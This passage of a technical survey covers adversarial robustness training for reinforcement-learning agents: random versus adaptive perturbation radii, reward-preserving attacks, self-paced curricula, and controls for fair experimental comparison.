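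There is little evidence in reinforcement learning on the shape of the radius distribution. Schott and colleagues mention truncated normal distributions and mixtures as options for their adaptive method, but they use a uniform distribution for their random-radius baseline. Satheesh and colleagues also use a uniform baseline, and neither paper compares it with another shape.

### How often to redraw

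An image classifier makes one decision per image, so the obvious rule is to draw a new radius for each image. A reinforcement learning episode has many connected decisions, and the program can redraw the radius at every step, once per episode, or at some interval in between. If it draws uniformly from 0 to 0.3 and episodes last 1,000 steps, the average radius over training is 0.15 under all of these schedules. But redrawing at every step gives each episode an average radius close to 0.15, while drawing once per episode holds the radius at a single value between 0 and 0.3 for all 1,000 steps.

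| Redraw | Standard deviation of an episode's mean radius | What an episode contains |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.003 | Radii scattered from 0 to 0.3, with a mean very close to 0.15 |
| Every 100 steps | 0.027 | About three blocks of 100 steps above 0.2 |
| Every episode | 0.087 | One radius throughout, above 0.2 in a third of episodes |

When the radius is redrawn at every step, the agent rarely faces a sustained strong attack. Only about 1% of episodes contain ten consecutive steps with a radius above 0.2. When the radius is drawn once per episode, it stays above 0.2 throughout a third of episodes and below 0.1 throughout another third.

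Redrawing the radius at every step can also be harder for the agent than drawing it once per episode. Suppose a robot earns 5 points per step until it falls, never falls at radii up to 0.2, and has a 1% chance of falling at each step with a larger radius. With one draw per episode, two-thirds of episodes run to the end and the average return is about 3,500. With a draw at every step, about a third of the steps in every episode are dangerous, so the robot nearly always falls before the end and averages about 1,440. Training curves from the two settings are therefore not comparable.

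Domain randomisation usually draws once per episode, as in *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023). *Crossing The Gap* (2020) describes an alternative that pushes the simulated robot with random forces redrawn at every step. This is simpler to tune but gives the agent no lasting change in the physics to adapt to. Some methods combine the two rates. *HiLo* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot to walk, gives each motor a random force that changes at every simulation step and an offset that lasts the whole episode.

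Peng and colleagues also redrew parameters at different rates, keeping masses and friction constant within an episode but changing sensor noise and the delay between actions at every step. Holding the delay constant cut success on the real arm from 89% to 29%, and removing the sensor noise cut it to 25%. Fixing the link masses cut it only to 64%, and fixing the puck's friction cut it to 48%. These tests show that variation within an episode can matter a great deal, but they don't compare redraw intervals for the same parameter.

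For each episode, the program drew an average extra delay between 1 and 8 milliseconds, then drew the individual delays around that average. A random-radius run could copy this by drawing a ceiling for each episode and then a radius below that ceiling at every step. With M at 0.3, this would lower the mean radius to 0.075, so M might have to rise to compensate.

Drawing the radius once per episode is the best default, because both the averaged objective and the usual test hold the radius constant along each trajectory. The agent still trains against changing perturbations, since the attack can change direction at every step.

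Neither Schott and colleagues nor Satheesh and colleagues state how often their random-radius baselines draw a new radius. Schott and colleagues' adaptive method draws one at every step. If their baseline drew one less often, the comparison would mix the effect of adapting the radius with the effect of redrawing it more often.

The order of the radii matters too. A linear schedule that rises from 0 to M over the whole run gives the same distribution of radii as a uniform random draw, but starts with the weak attacks. Satheesh and colleagues include both as baselines, so the difference in their results mostly reflects the order.

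### Telling the agent the radius

If the radius stays constant for an episode, an agent with memory may be able to estimate it. For example, a position reading that jumps by more than the robot could have moved suggests a large radius. If the program redraws the radius independently at every step, past observations contain no information about the next radius.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that memory is common in domain randomisation for this reason. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, a network with memory succeeded on the real arm in 89% of trials, compared with 67% for a memoryless network and 70% for one that received the last eight observations and actions. The trials were few (28, 12 and 20, respectively), and the gap between the networks with and without memory is only about 1.4 standard errors. The network with memory also did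 best in simulation, succeeding in 91% of trials, compared with 83% and 87% for the other two. An attacker could make the radius harder to estimate than a mass or a friction coefficient, because it can choose false observations that look consistent with each other.

A simpler option is to give the radius only to the critic, the network that estimates future returns during training. Peng and colleagues did this with their physics parameters, giving the true values to the critic but not to the policy. This reduces the noise in the learning signal. The finished agent does not need the radius because it does not use the critic after training.

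The radius is an especially important network input in KL-based training. In the worst-case formula of Satheesh and colleagues, a weight β controls how strongly low-value next states count, and the best β depends on the radius. Their network for β receives the state and action but not the radius. It can adjust to a radius that changes slowly, but random draws may change the best β faster than the network can adjust, which would put the random-radius baseline at a disadvantage. Adding the radius to the network's inputs would remove the problem.

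The agent can also receive the radius as an input, making its policy radius-conditioned. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* similarly conditions policies on physics parameters. Satheesh and colleagues treat the radius as a context in their theory but write the policy without it, and the agents of Schott and colleagues receive only the perturbed observation. Neither paper tests a radius-conditioned agent.

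To measure how much return an agent loses by compromising between radii, the experimenter can train one agent with the radius as an input and one without, using the same draws, and compare their returns at each test radius. In the example of the two gaits, the difference would be 2,000 with no attack and zero at radii above 0.12. The conditioned agent should not serve as a baseline while it is given the true radius, because a real attacker does not announce it. An operator would have to set the input by hand, and always setting it to M would probably produce an agent much like one trained at a fixed radius of M.

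## What both baselines miss and how adaptive methods set the radius

Neither baseline adjusts the radius to the agent's state or progress during training. But the same perturbation can be harmless in one state and fatal in another, and a radius too large for an untrained agent to learn from may be too small to improve a trained one. Adaptive-radius training accounts for one or both of these differences.

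### The narrow bridge

Schott and colleagues use the example of a narrow bridge to illustrate how states differ. On open ground, nearby positions lead to much the same future, so an agent that misjudges its position can recover. An adversary there could hide nearly all the information in the observations without doing lasting harm. On the bridge, one wrong step can end the episode, and if the attack is strong enough, no amount of training will get the agent across.

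If a detour reduces the reward only slightly, a robust agent should take it, and it can learn to do so from strong attacks near the bridge. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the attacks must leave the agent some way to cross, or it never receives the reward. Schott and colleagues call the ability to recover from perturbations local robustness, and the preference for safer routes global robustness.

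Suppose the bridge is the only route and takes five steps to cross, and the agent can cross only if the radius is at most 0.1 at every step. On open ground, it can handle a radius of 0.3.

| Rule for the radius | Episodes in which the agent can cross | Radius on open ground |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | None | 0.3 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | All | 0.1 |
| Random from 0 to 0.3, redrawn every step | 1 in 243 | 0.15 on average |
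| Random from 0 to 0.3, drawn once per episode | 1 in 3 | 0.15 on average, but at most 0.1 whenever crossing is possible |
| 0.1 on the bridge, 0.3 elsewhere | All | 0.3 |

Only the last rule gives the agent both strong attacks and a chance to reach the goal, but it requires knowing where the bridge is.

Schott and colleagues also studied a small grid world with known rules. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top-left one, but some cells along the way end the episode with a reward of −1. The adversary changes the transition probabilities, so the agent can land in a different cell from the one it chose. Robust value iteration, a standard algorithm that assumes the worst transitions in the whole ball at every step, produced an agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. When the algorithm instead assumed weaker attacks wherever full-strength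 ones would destroy too much of the achievable reward, the agent reached the goal.

Both baselines also ignore changes in the agent's capability during training. Satheesh and colleagues found that training at the full KL radius from the start often produced flat learning curves, for example with PPO on Hopper. A warm-up raises the radius gradually, but at a preset pace whether or not the agent keeps up. Random draws give an untrained agent some weak attacks to learn from, but these attacks remain just as frequent after the agent has mastered them.

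### Reward-preserving attacks

The method of Schott and colleagues puts a floor under the return that the attack must leave achievable. For an agent that takes action a in state s, the floor is

floor(s, a) = Q_worst(s, a) + α × [ Q_nominal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

where Q_nominal is the highest return any policy could earn from there without an attack, Q_worst is the highest return any policy could earn against the strongest attack in the full ball, and α is a number between 0 and 1. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy fully adapted to it could still earn at least the floor.

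Suppose the nominal value is 100, the worst-case value is 20 and α is 0.6. The floor is then 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68, so an attack that leaves 75 achievable is allowed and one that leaves only 60 is too strong. Setting α to 0 allows every attack in the ball, while setting it to 1 allows only attacks under which a well-adapted policy could still earn the full 100. With α at 0.6, the agent can learn a policy that earns at least 68 under any given allowed attack, though its current policy may earn far less.

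The choice of α also determines when the agent learns to avoid the bridge. If the attack reduces every route to its worst-case value, each route is worth a weighted average of that value and its nominal value. The table adds two possible detours to the example.

| Route | Nominal value | Worst-case value | Floor with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Short detour | 90 | 70 | 82 |
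| Long detour | 80 | 45 | 66 |

The agent prefers the short detour to the bridge and the bridge to the long detour. Schott and colleagues prove more generally that the agent prefers a safer route if its gain in worst-case value is more than α/(1 − α) times its loss in nominal value, apart from a correction for routes whose values stay above their floors. With α = 0.6, the factor is 1.5, so the long detour's 20-point loss in nominal value requires a worst-case gain of more than 30 points, and it gains only 25. With α = 0.3, the factor drops to 0.43 and the required gain to about 9 points, so the agent prefers the long detour to the bridge.

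The maximum radius still matters because it determines the worst-case values. If the ball is so large that the worst attack reduces every route's value to zero, the three floors become 60, 54 and 48, and the bridge is the best choice for any α. Schott and colleagues prove that, with a large enough ball, the best route without an attack is also the best route under a reward-preserving one. The agent can then learn to recover from perturbations, but it has no reason to avoid dangerous places. An adaptive method therefore needs a search over maximum radii, as the random-radius baseline does.

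In a small environment with known rules, an algorithm can calculate the floors exactly. It starts every state and action at the maximum radius, then slowly lowers the radius wherever the attacked value is below the floor and raises it elsewhere. (The paper gives a decrease for both cases, which must be a misprint.) Schott and colleagues expect the algorithm to reach a locally stable set of radii, but they can't guarantee that it is the best one.

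### Choosing a radius with a critic

Nobody can calculate the best achievable returns for a simulated robot, so Schott and colleagues instead estimate the returns of a reference policy, a copy of the agent that lags behind it. After each round of training, the copy's network weights move a tenth of the way towards the agent's.

Two critics estimate the reference policy's return, and both take the radius as an extra input. The constant-radius critic assumes that the radius stays the same for the rest of the episode. Its estimates at zero and at the maximum radius replace the nominal and worst-case values in the formula for the floor. The adaptive critic estimates the return if the next perturbation has a given radius and all later ones follow the reward-preserving rule. Attacks on observations happen before the agent chooses an action, so for these attacks both critics use only the state and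 the radius.

At each training step, the program then does the following:

1. It computes the floor from the constant-radius critic's two estimates.
2. It runs the adaptive critic on 40 candidate radii. The largest is the maximum radius, 0.3, and each of the others is three-quarters of the one before (0.225, 0.169, 0.127 and so on, down to about 0.000004).
3. It takes the largest candidate whose estimated return is at least the floor. This is the limit for the current state, written η*.
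4. It draws the actual radius from an exponential distribution based on η*, and perturbs the observation by that distance in the direction a gradient attack finds.

For example, if the floor is 68 and the adaptive critic estimates 55 at a radius of 0.3, 63 at 0.225 and 70 at 0.169, the limit is 0.169. On a bridge, the estimates might stay below the floor until the radius falls to 0.01. The candidate radii are closer together near zero, so the search is most precise at small radii, where small differences matter most.

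The sampling rule in the last step makes the chance of drawing a radius above x equal to

P(η > x) = 0.01^(x/η*)

so 1% of draws exceed the limit. The program draws radii instead of always using the limit because the critics need examples from the whole range to make accurate estimates. Most draws are far below the limit, with an average of about a fifth of it. The program caps the draws at 0.5, which is higher than the 0.3 used to compute the floor, because Schott and colleagues found that occasional very strong attacks helped.

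The critics have to keep learning throughout training because the changing agent visits states they have not seen, where their estimates can be badly wrong. According to Schott and colleagues, the limits may then collapse to zero or jump to the maximum, and the agent can lose its robustness or even its nominal performance. Logging the limits is therefore useful, because a run in which nearly all of them are at zero or the maximum is no longer adapting to the state.

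Reward-preserving training adapts its limits to each state, and because the critics follow a copy of the agent, the limits also change as the agent improves.

### The self-paced curriculum

The method of Satheesh and colleagues adapts only over time. It keeps a single KL radius and updates it after each round of training, looking for the radius ε that gives the highest value of

V(π, ε) − p(M − ε)²

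where V is the agent's worst-case return at that radius, M is the maximum radius and p is a pacing parameter (α in the paper, but unrelated to the α of reward-preserving attacks). The worst-case return falls as the radius grows, which favours a small radius, while the penalty favours the maximum.

To balance the two, the program needs to know how fast the worst-case return falls as the radius grows. The weight β from the worst-case formula, called the dual variable, provides this. It acts as a price, since a slightly larger radius costs the agent about β per unit of radius at each step. Adding up the discounted costs over all future steps multiplies the average price by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99. The update is

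new ε = ε + λ × [ 2p(M − ε) − (γ/(1 − γ)) × β̄ ]

where β̄ is the average price over a batch of recent experience and λ is a step size. The program keeps the result between 0 and M.

For example, take M = 1, p = 10, λ = 0.001 and a current radius of 0.1. The pull towards the maximum is 2 × 10 × 0.9 = 18. If the average price is 0.05, the opposing push is 4.95, so the radius rises to 0.113. If the price is 0.2, the push is 19.8 and the radius falls slightly. If the price stays at 0.05, the radius settles at about 0.75, where the two forces are equal. Training can therefore end well below the maximum radius, so results for this method should include the final radius.

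The method does not adapt the radius to each state, although it has the information to do so. The network for β outputs a separate β for every state and action, but the update averages them into one number, and the resulting radius applies everywhere. Suppose 1% of the agent's experience comes from the bridge, where β is 5, and β is zero elsewhere. The average is 0.05, so the radius rises to 0.75 on the bridge as well.

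Satheesh and colleagues treat a low value of the dual variable β as a sign that the agent has mastered the current radius, but β can be low for other reasons. For small radii, β is roughly the standard deviation of the next state's value divided by √(2ε). If an agent fails whichever state it reaches, its possible next states have similar values, so β is also low. β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a pacing parameter that suits one task may be wrong for another. In their tests, however, the method stayed robust when they changed the pacing parameter or the step size by an order of magnitude.

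A bigger problem is that a KL ball leaves deterministic transitions unchanged, so enlarging the radius has no effect and the exact value of β is zero. The update then doesn't depend on the agent and closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each time, 2% with the settings above. The simulated robots in these experiments move deterministically once an episode has started. The network's estimates of β may still be above zero, but it is unclear what they measure in that case. Running the same update with β set to zero would show how much β contributes.

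### Earlier adaptive methods

Wu and Vorobeychik (*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, 2022) measured the agent's capability directly by testing it. Their method for Atari games works through a list of radii in steps of 1/255. At each radius, it trains up to a set number of copies of the best agent so far, tests them with and without attacks, and keeps the best one. If that agent is already robust at the next few radii, the method can skip them.

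In the game BankHeist, Wu and Vorobeychik compared one training run per radius with up to three, starting both from an agent that already had some robustness. At a test radius of 10/255, the agent from the single runs scored 60 and the agent from the repeated runs scored 1,224, though the repeated runs could use up to three times as much training. Steadily raising the radius was therefore not enough here, because one bad run could spoil all the later ones.

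A2P-SAC, by Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, attacks the agent's actions instead of its observations. The robot carries out a mixture of two actions

(1 − ε) × agent's action + ε × adversary's action

where ε is a mixing coefficient that starts at 0.1. The program tracks a moving average of the distance between the two actions. According to the paper's equations, ε rises when the current distance is below that average and falls when it is above. The paper's text describes the opposite, weakening the attack when the actions are close, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the published code. Although the paper describes the perturbation as chosen for each sample, the equations use one running coefficient, and neither the agent's return nor the danger of the current state enters into them.

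Liu and colleagues compared this rule with a coefficient drawn at random in each training epoch, and the adaptive version did better on Hopper and Walker when they changed the robot's mass and friction. But another of their experiments gives little sign that adapting the coefficient made the agent more robust. They varied the weight that the moving average gives to past distances. With a weight of 1, the average stays at its starting value of zero, so every distance is above it and ε can only fall. Once ε reaches zero, training is ordinary SAC. That agent scored 2,972 on Hopper without an attack and 2,566 under an observation attack, compared with 3,043 and 2,621 for the agent with the best weight. The gap under attack is small relative to the standard deviations, which were about 800.

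The table compares these methods with the two baselines.

| Method | What the radius responds to | Adapts over time | Adapts by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | Nothing | No, apart from a preset warm-up | No |
| Random radius | Nothing | No | No |
| Bootstrapped curriculum | Test scores | Yes | No |
| A2P-SAC (mixing coefficient) | Distance between two actions | Yes | No |
| Self-paced curriculum | Average price of a larger radius | Yes | No |
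| Reward-preserving attacks | Estimated return from the current state | Yes | Yes |

Wu and Vorobeychik argued in 2022 that adapting the difficulty to each input, as is done for some image classifiers, is "not meaningful" in deep reinforcement learning, because success depends on the total reward rather than any single prediction. Using a critic largely resolves this objection, since it estimates the total future reward from each state. The drawback of adapting by state is that it relies on the critic's estimate, which can be wrong in a way that a test score can't.

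### Does easing off train for the wrong threat?

A real attacker has no reason to hold back in the states where the agent is most vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that small perturbations at critical decision points can push an agent off course, so their timing matters as much as their size. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) describes a learned attacker that jams the control signals of a simulated pole-balancing cart. In one representative episode, it waited, then jammed continuously until the pole fell at 0.56 seconds, and was active for 57% of that time. A simpler attacker that jammed from the start took 0.64 seconds. Jamming has no radius, but the example shows that an attacker can learn when to attack.

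Reward-preserving training gives the agent almost no practice against such an attacker. Under the sampling rule, the chance of drawing a radius more than three times the limit is one in a million. If the limit on the bridge is 0.1, an agent that spent all 30 million of its training steps there would face a radius above 0.3 only about 30 times. Methods that train against a learned attacker, such as SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA, instead give the agent the most practice where it is weakest.

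Schott and colleagues reply that if no policy can cross the bridge under a full-radius attack, the agent has nothing to learn from facing one there. Training with weaker attacks on the bridge doesn't make the agent do worse against a full-radius attacker, who will win however the agent was trained, and it prepares the agent for weaker attackers. This argument is sound when the bridge is the only route and is impossible to cross at the full radius.

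It is weaker when there is a detour. In the earlier example with α = 0.6, the agent learns to take the bridge instead of the long detour. A full-strength attacker can then limit its return to at most 20, whereas the detour would have guaranteed 45. The objection is correct here, because training against weakened attacks has taught the agent the wrong route for a full-strength attacker. Lowering α fixes this example, but the agent's return is then 20 points lower whenever there is no attack.

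The reply also fails if the agent could cross the bridge at the full radius but has not yet learned how. This may be common. For example, the Hopper task on which Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained agents collapsed was still solvable. In such cases, weaker attacks make sense as a stage in training but not as its end point. A reward-preserving attack is defined in terms of the best possible policy, but the critics measure a recent copy of the agent, so they can't distinguish a bridge that nobody could cross from one that this agent has not learned to cross. The limit may rise as the agent improves, but it is not guaranteed to reach the full radius. A curriculum that ends at the maximum radius handles this case better, provided that the agent keeps up.

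Solvability is harder to define for attacks on observations. Schott and colleagues' theory assumes that each observation identifies one state, but an attack can make the bridge and the open ground look the same. There may then be no single best policy, so the return achievable from the bridge depends on what the agent gives up elsewhere and whether it can remember where it was. The solvability argument is clearest for attacks on the environment's dynamics, but all of Schott and colleagues' deep-learning experiments used observation attacks.

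The objection also holds only if training against strong attacks would have protected the agent, which is not always true. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained agents under attack in two grid worlds and on a pole-balancing task. They separated the effect of this training from that of a cautious rule for choosing actions, which tracks every state the agent could really be in and picks the action with the best worst-case value. Most of the robustness came from using the rule at test time. Agents trained under attack but tested without the rule did about as well as agents with standard training.

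This result applies only partly to the methods in this section. The agents of Venkatesh and colleagues learned the values of true states, so their training, unlike that of Schott and colleagues, could not teach them how to respond to false observations. Still, the result suggests that a cautious rule at test time could protect an agent on the bridge without full-strength attacks in training. But the rule needs extra computation at every step, and in one of the grid worlds it made the agent too cautious when there was no attack.

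The tests by Schott and colleagues address the objection only in part. They attacked every step at a constant radius, so the reward-preserving agent faced the full test radius even in its weakest states, and it still did better than both baselines. But the perturbations came from simple one-step attacks, not from an attacker trained against each agent. The only task was HalfCheetah, in which the episode continues even if the robot falls over, so it probably has few states where a mistake does as much harm as on the bridge. The objection would matter most against an attacker with a limited total budget, who could save it for a few large perturbations at critical moments, but the tests did not include one.

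## Giving every method equal training conditions

An adaptive agent may outperform both baselines because of its radius rule, but also because it trained for longer, started from a better network or received more tuning. The table lists the conditions that must match before an experimenter can attribute the difference to the radius rule.

| Condition | What to keep equal |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The saved network from which each method begins |
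| Environment steps | All steps, including those that train an adversary or measure progress |
| Network size | The agent's own policy and value networks |
| Attack direction | The search method, its number of steps and the network it attacks |
| Extra networks and compute | Total computing time, or a longer run for the cheaper method |
| Largest radius ever met | The cap on training radii, including rare draws above the usual maximum |
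| Number of settings tried | The size of each method's search and the rule for picking the winner |

A fair comparison requires equal training conditions as well as the same tests. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 algorithms under the same 220 disturbances, but trained each one with "its native training procedure and prescribed budget". That suits a survey of how well existing methods work as designed. But Chen and colleagues point out that the gains also reflect the strength of the underlying learning algorithm. A comparison of radius rules should therefore use one learning algorithm throughout.

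### Checkpoints, steps and compute

The starting checkpoint can matter more than the radius rule. In *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) trained simulated robots against disturbances to their motor commands, starting either from scratch or from an agent pre-trained on recordings of an expert. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the pre-trained agent scored 91.6 under attack and the agent trained from scratch scored 24.0, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. With no attack, the scores were 130.0 and 34.4.

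Schott and colleagues removed this difference by starting every method from the same SAC agent, which had trained for 20 million steps without attacks. With a single checkpoint, repeated runs differ only in the later training, so the result may be specific to that checkpoint. It is better to pre-train several agents, start every method from each of them, and compare runs that share a checkpoint.

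Andam and colleagues trained all their methods for 2 million environment steps with the same policy network, which had two layers of 64 units. Counting steps is harder for adaptive methods. The adaptive schedule of Ayabe and colleagues regularly runs extra test episodes to decide how often to disturb the robot, and the curriculum of Wu and Vorobeychik trains several copies of an agent and discards all but one. The total should include the steps used by the test episodes and the discarded copies, because both are part of how these methods adapt.

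Methods trained for the same number of steps can still use different amounts of compute. In the experiments by Andam and colleagues, training took between 2.2 and 3.2 hours depending on the method. Reward-preserving training adds two critics with roughly 200,000 weights each, compared with about 140,000 in the agent's policy network. Each update of the adaptive critic also evaluates 40 candidate radii for each of the 1,000 stored steps in a batch. The finished agent is no larger because it acts without these critics. However, a baseline given the same computing time could have trained for more steps.

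If the adaptive method takes 1.5 times as long per step, the experimenter can train the baseline for 1.5 times as many steps. The experimenter should report the baseline's results at both the original and the longer training length, because longer training sometimes makes an agent worse.

### The same attack, up to the same maximum

Two agents trained at the same radius can face very different attacks. Ayabe and colleagues compared two kinds of disturbance with the same size limit. One was static, prepared in advance and unchanged during an episode, and the other was recalculated at every step. The table shows the results for Ant after 3 million steps.

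| Training | No attack | Static attack | Attack recalculated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 119.9 | −21.0 | 72.1 |
| Against static disturbances | 130.8 | 118.5 | 49.6 |
| Against recalculated disturbances | 130.4 | 103.1 | 97.1 |

Training against static disturbances made Ant more vulnerable to the recalculated attack than it had been after pre-training alone, although the size limit was the same. On the other two robots, the same training helped against both attacks, but less against the recalculated one.

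Every method also has to calculate its attack direction from the same version of the agent's network. Reward-preserving training uses a copy that lags behind the current network. If a baseline used the current network instead, its attacks would probably be more damaging, and it would face a harder task at the same radius.

Reward-preserving training has a maximum radius of 0.3 but caps its draws at 0.5, so it is easy to set the baseline's largest radius incorrectly. If the maximum radius were 0.3 throughout a run of 30 million steps, about 300,000 steps would have a radius above 0.3, including about 14,000 at the cap. A baseline that draws radii uniformly from 0 to 0.3 would include none of these larger attacks. Drawing 1% of its radii between 0.3 and 0.5 instead would largely remove this difference.

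### Equal tuning effort

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning can change a comparison. They trained ten algorithms on recorded data, with about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. In 92% of these combinations, the score varied more between settings than between random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). Tuning also changed the ranking. On 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL did worse than BCQ with settings based on the original papers, but better once both were tuned.

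In the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 hyperparameter settings tried, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. None of these agents trained under attack, so the numbers may not carry over exactly, but adversarial training adds more hyperparameters to tune.

A larger search also gives a method an advantage unrelated to its quality. Suppose every setting of every method has a true return of 5,000, and measured returns vary around it with a standard deviation of 500. A search over five values of one parameter tries five settings, and the best will measure about 5,580 on average. A search over five values of each of three parameters tries 125 settings, and the best will measure about 6,290. The baselines have one radius parameter, while reward-preserving training has three parameters (α, the maximum radius and the cap), and Schott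 and colleagues searched over all three.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends testing at least the same number of settings for every algorithm. In its example, two algorithms get six settings each: six values of the first algorithm's only parameter, and three values of one parameter combined with two of another for the second. If a baseline has only a radius to tune, the experimenter can use its remaining settings to vary the learning rate, the share of attacked steps or the length of the warm-up. The experimenter could draw 25 random combinations from each method's ranges, which is the low end of the range Omi and colleagues found practical.

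### Keeping the final test separate

Giving each method an equal search over settings makes the comparison fairer, but the winning setting's score still overstates its performance because it won partly by luck. In the data of Omi and colleagues, scores among the best quarter of settings varied about as much between settings as between seeds, so choosing among good settings largely means choosing lucky runs.

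Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, measured the effect by retraining the winning settings with new seeds. On Acrobot, a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing up quickly, the settings found by one tuning program had an average score of 71 on the tuning seeds and 341 on new seeds, where lower is better. Settings from a simple random search scored 78 on the tuning seeds and 137 on new ones. Eimer and colleagues warn that it is unfair to report results on tuning seeds for a new method and on fresh seeds for its baselines. They recommend giving all methods the same tuning budget and testing them on the same fresh seeds.

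Using very few seeds to choose settings can even produce the wrong ranking of algorithms. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes 10,000 simulated experiments that used three seeds to choose settings on a subset of tasks and 250 seeds to evaluate the chosen settings. Only about 40% of the experiments ranked the algorithms correctly, despite the large final evaluation.

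Robustness tests add a second way to overfit, because the experimenter also chooses the attacks and radii. After screening out weak agents, Andam and colleagues ran the full set of attackers against the rest and reported the agent with the best result. Each reported score is therefore the highest of several, and a method with more agents left after screening had more chances to get a high score.

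If the final test uses radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the experimenter could choose settings at 0.075, 0.125 and 0.175. This prevents a fixed-radius agent from winning because its training radius happens to be one of the test radii. Using different radii doesn't remove the effect of a lucky training run, because an agent that was lucky at 0.125 will probably look good at 0.1 and 0.15 too. The safest procedure is to choose settings at separate radii, retrain each method's chosen setting with new seeds and test only the new agents. The rule for choosing, such as the average return over the selection radii, should also be the same for all methods.

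### How much milder adaptive training can be

Even with all these conditions equal, the methods can differ in their exposure, the distribution of perturbation sizes that an agent meets during training. Reward-preserving training draws radii from an exponential distribution with 1% of its mass above the limit for the current state. If the limit is 0.3, then

mean radius = 0.3 / ln(100) ≈ 0.065

P(radius > 0.2) = 0.01^(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.046

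A uniform draw from 0 to 0.3 has a mean more than twice that of the exponential distribution. The last column of the table shows a uniform distribution with the same mean as the exponential one.

| | Exponential, limit 0.3 | Uniform, 0 to 0.3 | Uniform, 0 to 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius | 0.065 | 0.15 | 0.065 |
| Draws below 0.05 | 54% | 17% | 38% |
| Draws above 0.1 | 22% | 67% | 23% |
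| Draws above 0.2 | 5% | 33% | none |
| Draws above 0.3 | 1% | none | none |

The adaptive method's actual exposure is even lower, because the limit is below 0.3 wherever the critic's output indicates that the attack is too strong. If the limits average 0.15 over a run, the mean radius is about 0.033, less than a quarter of the uniform baseline's.

A better result for the adaptive agent may therefore come from milder training rather than from adapting to the state. Milder training leaves more of the learning signal intact and gives the agent more practice under nearly normal conditions, which should help its nominal return. It may also match the test radii better. Schott and colleagues tested the finished agents at radii of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Half of these are 0.05 or less, and about half of the exponential draws fall in that range, compared with only a sixth of the uniform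 draws.

### Two controls for exposure

The simpler control is a uniform baseline with the same mean radius as the adaptive run. Its maximum is twice that mean, so it draws radii from 0 to about 0.13 if the limit is always 0.3. Because the limits vary in practice, the experimenter should calculate the mean from the radii the adaptive run used. A grid of maxima for the random-radius baseline may already include a value close enough to serve as this control.

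This control matches the mean but not the shape of the distribution. A uniform draw from 0 to 0.13 never exceeds 0.13, while about 14% of the exponential draws do. If the adaptive agent wins only at a test radius of 0.2, the occasional strong attacks during its training may be the reason.

A stricter control reuses the adaptive method's own radii in a random order:

1. During the adaptive run, save the radius used at every step. For 30 million steps, this takes about 120 megabytes.
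2. Shuffle the list.
3. Train a new agent from the same checkpoint with the same attack, taking the next radius from the shuffled list at each step.

The new agent trains with the same radii in shuffled order, including the rare large ones, so the radii no longer depend on its state. For example, an adaptive method might use a radius of 0.1 on a narrow bridge and 0.3 elsewhere, with 10% of the steps on the bridge. After shuffling, each step on the bridge has only a 10% chance of getting the smaller radius. The agent needs the smaller radius for five steps in a row to cross, which happens on average once in 100,000 crossings. If adapting to the state matters as much as this example suggests, the shuffled agent should do far worse. If it does equally well, the gain came from the distribution of radii. The adaptive method might still be a convenient way to find a good distribution, but a random-radius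 baseline could then use that distribution without the critics.

Shuffling the whole list also removes any trend over time. To keep the trend, the experimenter can shuffle within short blocks of, for example, 100,000 steps.

| Control | Same mean | Same distribution | Same trend over training | Linked to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform with matched mean | Yes | No | No | No |
| Radii shuffled over the whole run | Yes | Yes | No | No |
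| Radii shuffled within short blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adaptive method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shuffling also breaks up runs of similar radii, such as several weak attacks in a row on the bridge, and how quickly the radius changes can itself affect the return. Replaying the unshuffled list from another seed preserves these runs while using radii chosen for a different agent's states. The replay should begin at a random point in an episode. Episodes start from similar positions, so the radii could otherwise still match the states.

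Experiments on curricula, in which an agent trains on a sequence of tasks, use similar controls. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a generated curriculum of six environments with 30 random sequences of six, both unsorted and sorted by difficulty. The generated curriculum succeeded every time at all three training lengths, and the random sequences never matched it. Sorting them helped only slightly, which suggests that the choice of environments mattered more than their order. Shuffling the generated curriculum would have tested this directly.

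Whether order matters also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), a DQN agent practised segments of a game level in normal, reversed or random order and won about 76% of its games with each. The agent learns from random samples of its last 50,000 steps, which mixes early and late experience. SAC also learns from stored steps, so it may be insensitive to the order of radii over short periods. But the SAC agent of Schott and colleagues stores only a million steps of a 30-million-step run, so slower trends in the radius can still affect it. Each stored step also keeps the radius together with the state in which it occurred, so the shuffled control can still detect an effect of adapting the radius to the state.

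### A study with equal average exposure

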